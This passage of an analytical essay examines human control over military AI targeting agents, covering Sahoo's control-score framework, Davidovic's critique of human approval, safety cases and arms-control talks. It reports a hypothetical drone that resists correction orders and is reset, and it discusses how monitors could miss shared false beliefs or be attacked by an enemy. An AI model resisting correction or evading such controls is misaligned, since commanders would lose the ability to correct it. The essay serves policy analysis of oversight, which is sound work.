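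The commander then resets the target beliefs of the drone that resists correction to neutral and has it rebuild them from verified sources. The software also flags the false feed so that the other drones stop using it. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86, and the mission has continued throughout.

The restriction was caused by the gap in beliefs, which was the lowest measure at minute 28, and not by the drone's disobedience. If that gap had been small, the score would have been 0.67, which would have triggered only extra monitoring even though a drone had ignored most of an order.

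The figures in Sahoo's example do not quite follow the framework's own definitions. For minute 28, Sahoo divides the drone's response to the correction (0.40) by the 0.6 standard for moderate corrections, but the figures for the start and minute 33 use the raw ratio. The raw ratio would have given a control score of 0.40 at minute 28, on the edge of the next level of restriction. The last measure also stays at 1.00 even though one drone in eight is not following its orders. These slips are minor, but they show that the numbers did not come from a working system. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration, and has not tested the framework in the field.

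A more serious problem is that the control score measures whether the agent and its operator agree, and they may agree on something false. If the commander had also believed the false data, the two would have had little or no gap in beliefs at minute 23, and the lowest measure would have been 0.85, which counts as normal operations. At Minab, both the staff and the software relied on an outdated record, so a control score might have stayed high until the missiles hit.

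The framework can also let a commander overrule an agent that is right. Suppose an agent found the Minab school in a business directory while its commander insisted that the building was a barracks. The agent would flag the disagreement and present its evidence, which could save the school. But if the commander still overruled it, the agent would have to defer. The software would treat continued resistance as a loss of control, and the commander could then reset the agent's correct belief.

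Sahoo also warns that an enemy could attack the controls themselves, for example by planting odd data to lower the score and force drones to stand down. Someone also has to watch six measures, answer alerts and confirm check-ins during a battle, which could exhaust the attention the framework is supposed to protect. The best parts may be those that need the least attention, such as tool restrictions enforced by software outside the agent and records of where each belief came from.

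### Proof before deployment

Other dangerous industries rely more on checks made before a system enters service. One such check is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are adequate, and a regulator has to accept the argument.

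For a targeting agent, a safety case might claim that a particular staff using a particular model will rarely nominate a protected site if they handle no more than a stated number of targets a day. The evidence would include exercises with planted errors, tests with outdated databases, and proof that the agent could not access weapon controls. Changing the model or doubling the pace would require reviewing the safety case again. Sahoo's control score could supply some of the evidence once the mission began, but could not replace the safety case.

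A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although the Ministry of Defence had commissioned and accepted a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the document was full of errors and that competent work would have exposed the fire risk. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. A defence department that had already promised to field a new model within 30 days could easily treat a safety case as a formality too.

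Another approach, staged certification, widens a system's permissions as its record improves. For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 the aviation regulator began allowing 120 minutes for suitable aircraft, and in 1988 it allowed up to 180. The 180-minute limit required more reliable engines, with a target of about one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, compared with one per 20,000 for the 120-minute limit.

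Regulators could gather that evidence safely because a plane can land on its remaining engine. The nearest equivalent in targeting is a wrong nomination that an independent check catches before a weapon is released. A force could run an agent silently in exercises, then let it propose recently photographed supply depots as targets, and allow harder targets only if its rate of caught errors stayed low. The check would have to be as separate from the agent as one engine is from the other, because their agreement would prove very little if both used the same database.

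Directive 3000.09 already requires senior approval at two stages for many autonomous weapons, though it may not cover an agent that only nominates targets. Armed forces also have less time than airlines, and an enemy can change tactics between stages. That is a reason to keep early permissions narrow, but it means a long clean record may be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in the next war.

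### Decisions made before the approval

Davidovic doubts that better controls can preserve human judgment in the parts of the kill chain where language-model agents merge intelligence or manage a battle. She does not object to every military use of AI, and thinks human involvement can reduce the risks of some uses, such as software that recognises objects for one-way attack drones.

She identifies four features that make these agents useful. They take initiative, for example by deciding when they have enough evidence and when to consult a person. They interpret ambiguous orders and reports. They divide a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder those as events unfold. They also store past events, so an agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a radar pattern resembles one that preceded an ambush. An operator who sees the agent treat two similar situations differently may not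 know whether it has detected a relevant difference or made a mistake.

Her argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People want human judgment in the kill chain for various reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. All of them need that judgment to form part of the explanation and justification for why a target was struck.
2. The way intelligence is merged and analysed does much to determine which target that is.
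3. When an agent does this work, it takes over the initiative and interpretation that people used to supply.
4. A person's approval at the end therefore does not meet the minimum in the first step.

Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man with murder. A police officer had told her that someone like the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owned the same type of gun, but had not told her that a video gave him an alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's choice of evidence explains it.

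Davidovic answers three objections, one of which is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She accepts that humans need not decide every step, but says the agent can change its goals so much in the field that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's would explain the result.

Another is that people could supervise the agent in real time. She replies that the agent makes too many decisions for a person to follow, so another AI would have to supervise it. The people supervising that second AI would be judging whether the machines were working as expected, not whether a truck was a lawful target.

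The objection closest to the Pentagon's position is that a commander still decides whether to strike. She answers it with the prosecutor example. The Minab case supports her answer, but only partly. The outdated record and the decision to ignore warnings about it explain the choice of the school far more than the final approval does, but there is no public evidence that an agent built on a language model handled that file.

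But commanders have always depended on evidence that someone else selected. In 1999 the officers who approved the strike on the Chinese embassy had only the information from the CIA and the databases. Davidovic could reply that people still explained that error, and that Congress could question the CIA's director about it. That reply is good if the purpose of human judgment is responsibility, but weaker if the purpose is safety, because the location was just as wrong coming from human analysts as it would have been from a machine.

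How much judgment an agent displaces may also depend on the design. A commander who sees only a finished picture is in the prosecutor's position, but one who has the original video, a separate analyst and an hour to use them might not be. Davidovic asks policymakers to limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome, but she offers no measure of how far is too far for it to count. She also leaves open whether it is enough for humans to supervise the AI that supervises the agent.

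Davidovic argues that the use of these agents cannot be justified for the foreseeable future, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces are already building or buying them. She wants governments to stop relying on human judgment as a central safeguard where it has no real effect, and to put more work into testing and into controls that a language model does not interpret. Her practical advice is close to Sahoo's, though she is far less hopeful about what it can restore. She also cites a 2025 position paper that goes further, M. L. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*.

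A broad ban on agents interpreting intelligence could also remove useful checks, such as searching recent images and business listings for signs of a school. A narrower rule might let agents raise doubts about targets but not propose new ones. An agent under this rule could still contribute to a wrong strike if staff took the lack of a warning as clearance, but it could not add a building to the target list.

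### Rules that officials cannot waive

A safeguard would be more secure in a statute than in a Pentagon directive. The January strategy created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Congress has worked on such rules through the annual defence bill. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision intended to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Committee approval does not make any of these provisions law. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should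 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to put strong safeguards in the fiscal 2027 bill, while Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the Senate's efforts leave important gaps in civilian protection.

A law that only required a human decision would not have saved the school in Minab, where a person apparently made one. The officers who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would also have met that requirement. A useful minimum standard would have to specify what the person needs before deciding, such as a recent image and a source independent of the agent. It would also have to vary with the target, because a crew facing an incoming missile could not follow a rule suited to strikes on buildings.

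The international talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern a narrower set of weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that two months later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the treaty's review conference to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

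The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

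Many states support a treaty, but some of those whose weapons matter most do not. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that more states supported a non-binding General Assembly resolution.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the holdouts, as governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. That treaty helped to make the weapons less acceptable, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, which shows that a ban can weaken when its members fear an enemy that never accepted it. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count landmines, but a drone that needs human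 approval to fire may differ from one that does not by a single software setting.

Even a strong treaty might not cover agents that nominate targets and wait for approval. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so these agents would probably fall outside that description. The experts' draft from December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Davidovic notes, but that applies to the use of the autonomous weapons the draft covers.

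The REAIM process, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, has a broader scope than the UN talks. Guidance from its global commission covers the whole life of an AI system and warns about the erosion of human judgment in decisions to use force, which would include agents that only advise. But REAIM, which held another summit in 2026, produces principles for states to endorse voluntarily and has no route to binding law. The UN talks could produce a treaty, but it might not cover most targeting software.

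### Where the positions really differ

The dispute is partly about how many wrong targets reviewers would catch at wartime pace. If staff caught nearly all the errors planted in a realistic exercise, the department's trust in command review would look much better justified. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, their approval would be close to what Davidovic calls "window dressing". Sahoo's proposal also depends on whether its measures would drop before a serious mistake happened, including one that the commander shared.

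The sides also make different assumptions about time. Those who stress enemy speed have in mind missiles and moving launchers, while many proposals for stricter review suit fixed targets such as buildings. A military command could report how many of its targets were of each kind, and how many it would have lost by waiting a day for a new photograph. Those figures would be more useful than further general arguments about speed. For a treaty, the equivalent questions are whether rivals would comply and whether anyone could detect violations.

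Better evidence about how often agents make mistakes would not settle whether to rule out some lethal uses. Suppose a military proved that its agent chose the wrong target once in 10,000 strikes, while its best human staff did so once in 1,000. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths would use the agent, as long as the number of strikes did not rise tenfold, but someone who believes that a person must have judged the reasons for each killing could still refuse and accept more mistakes.
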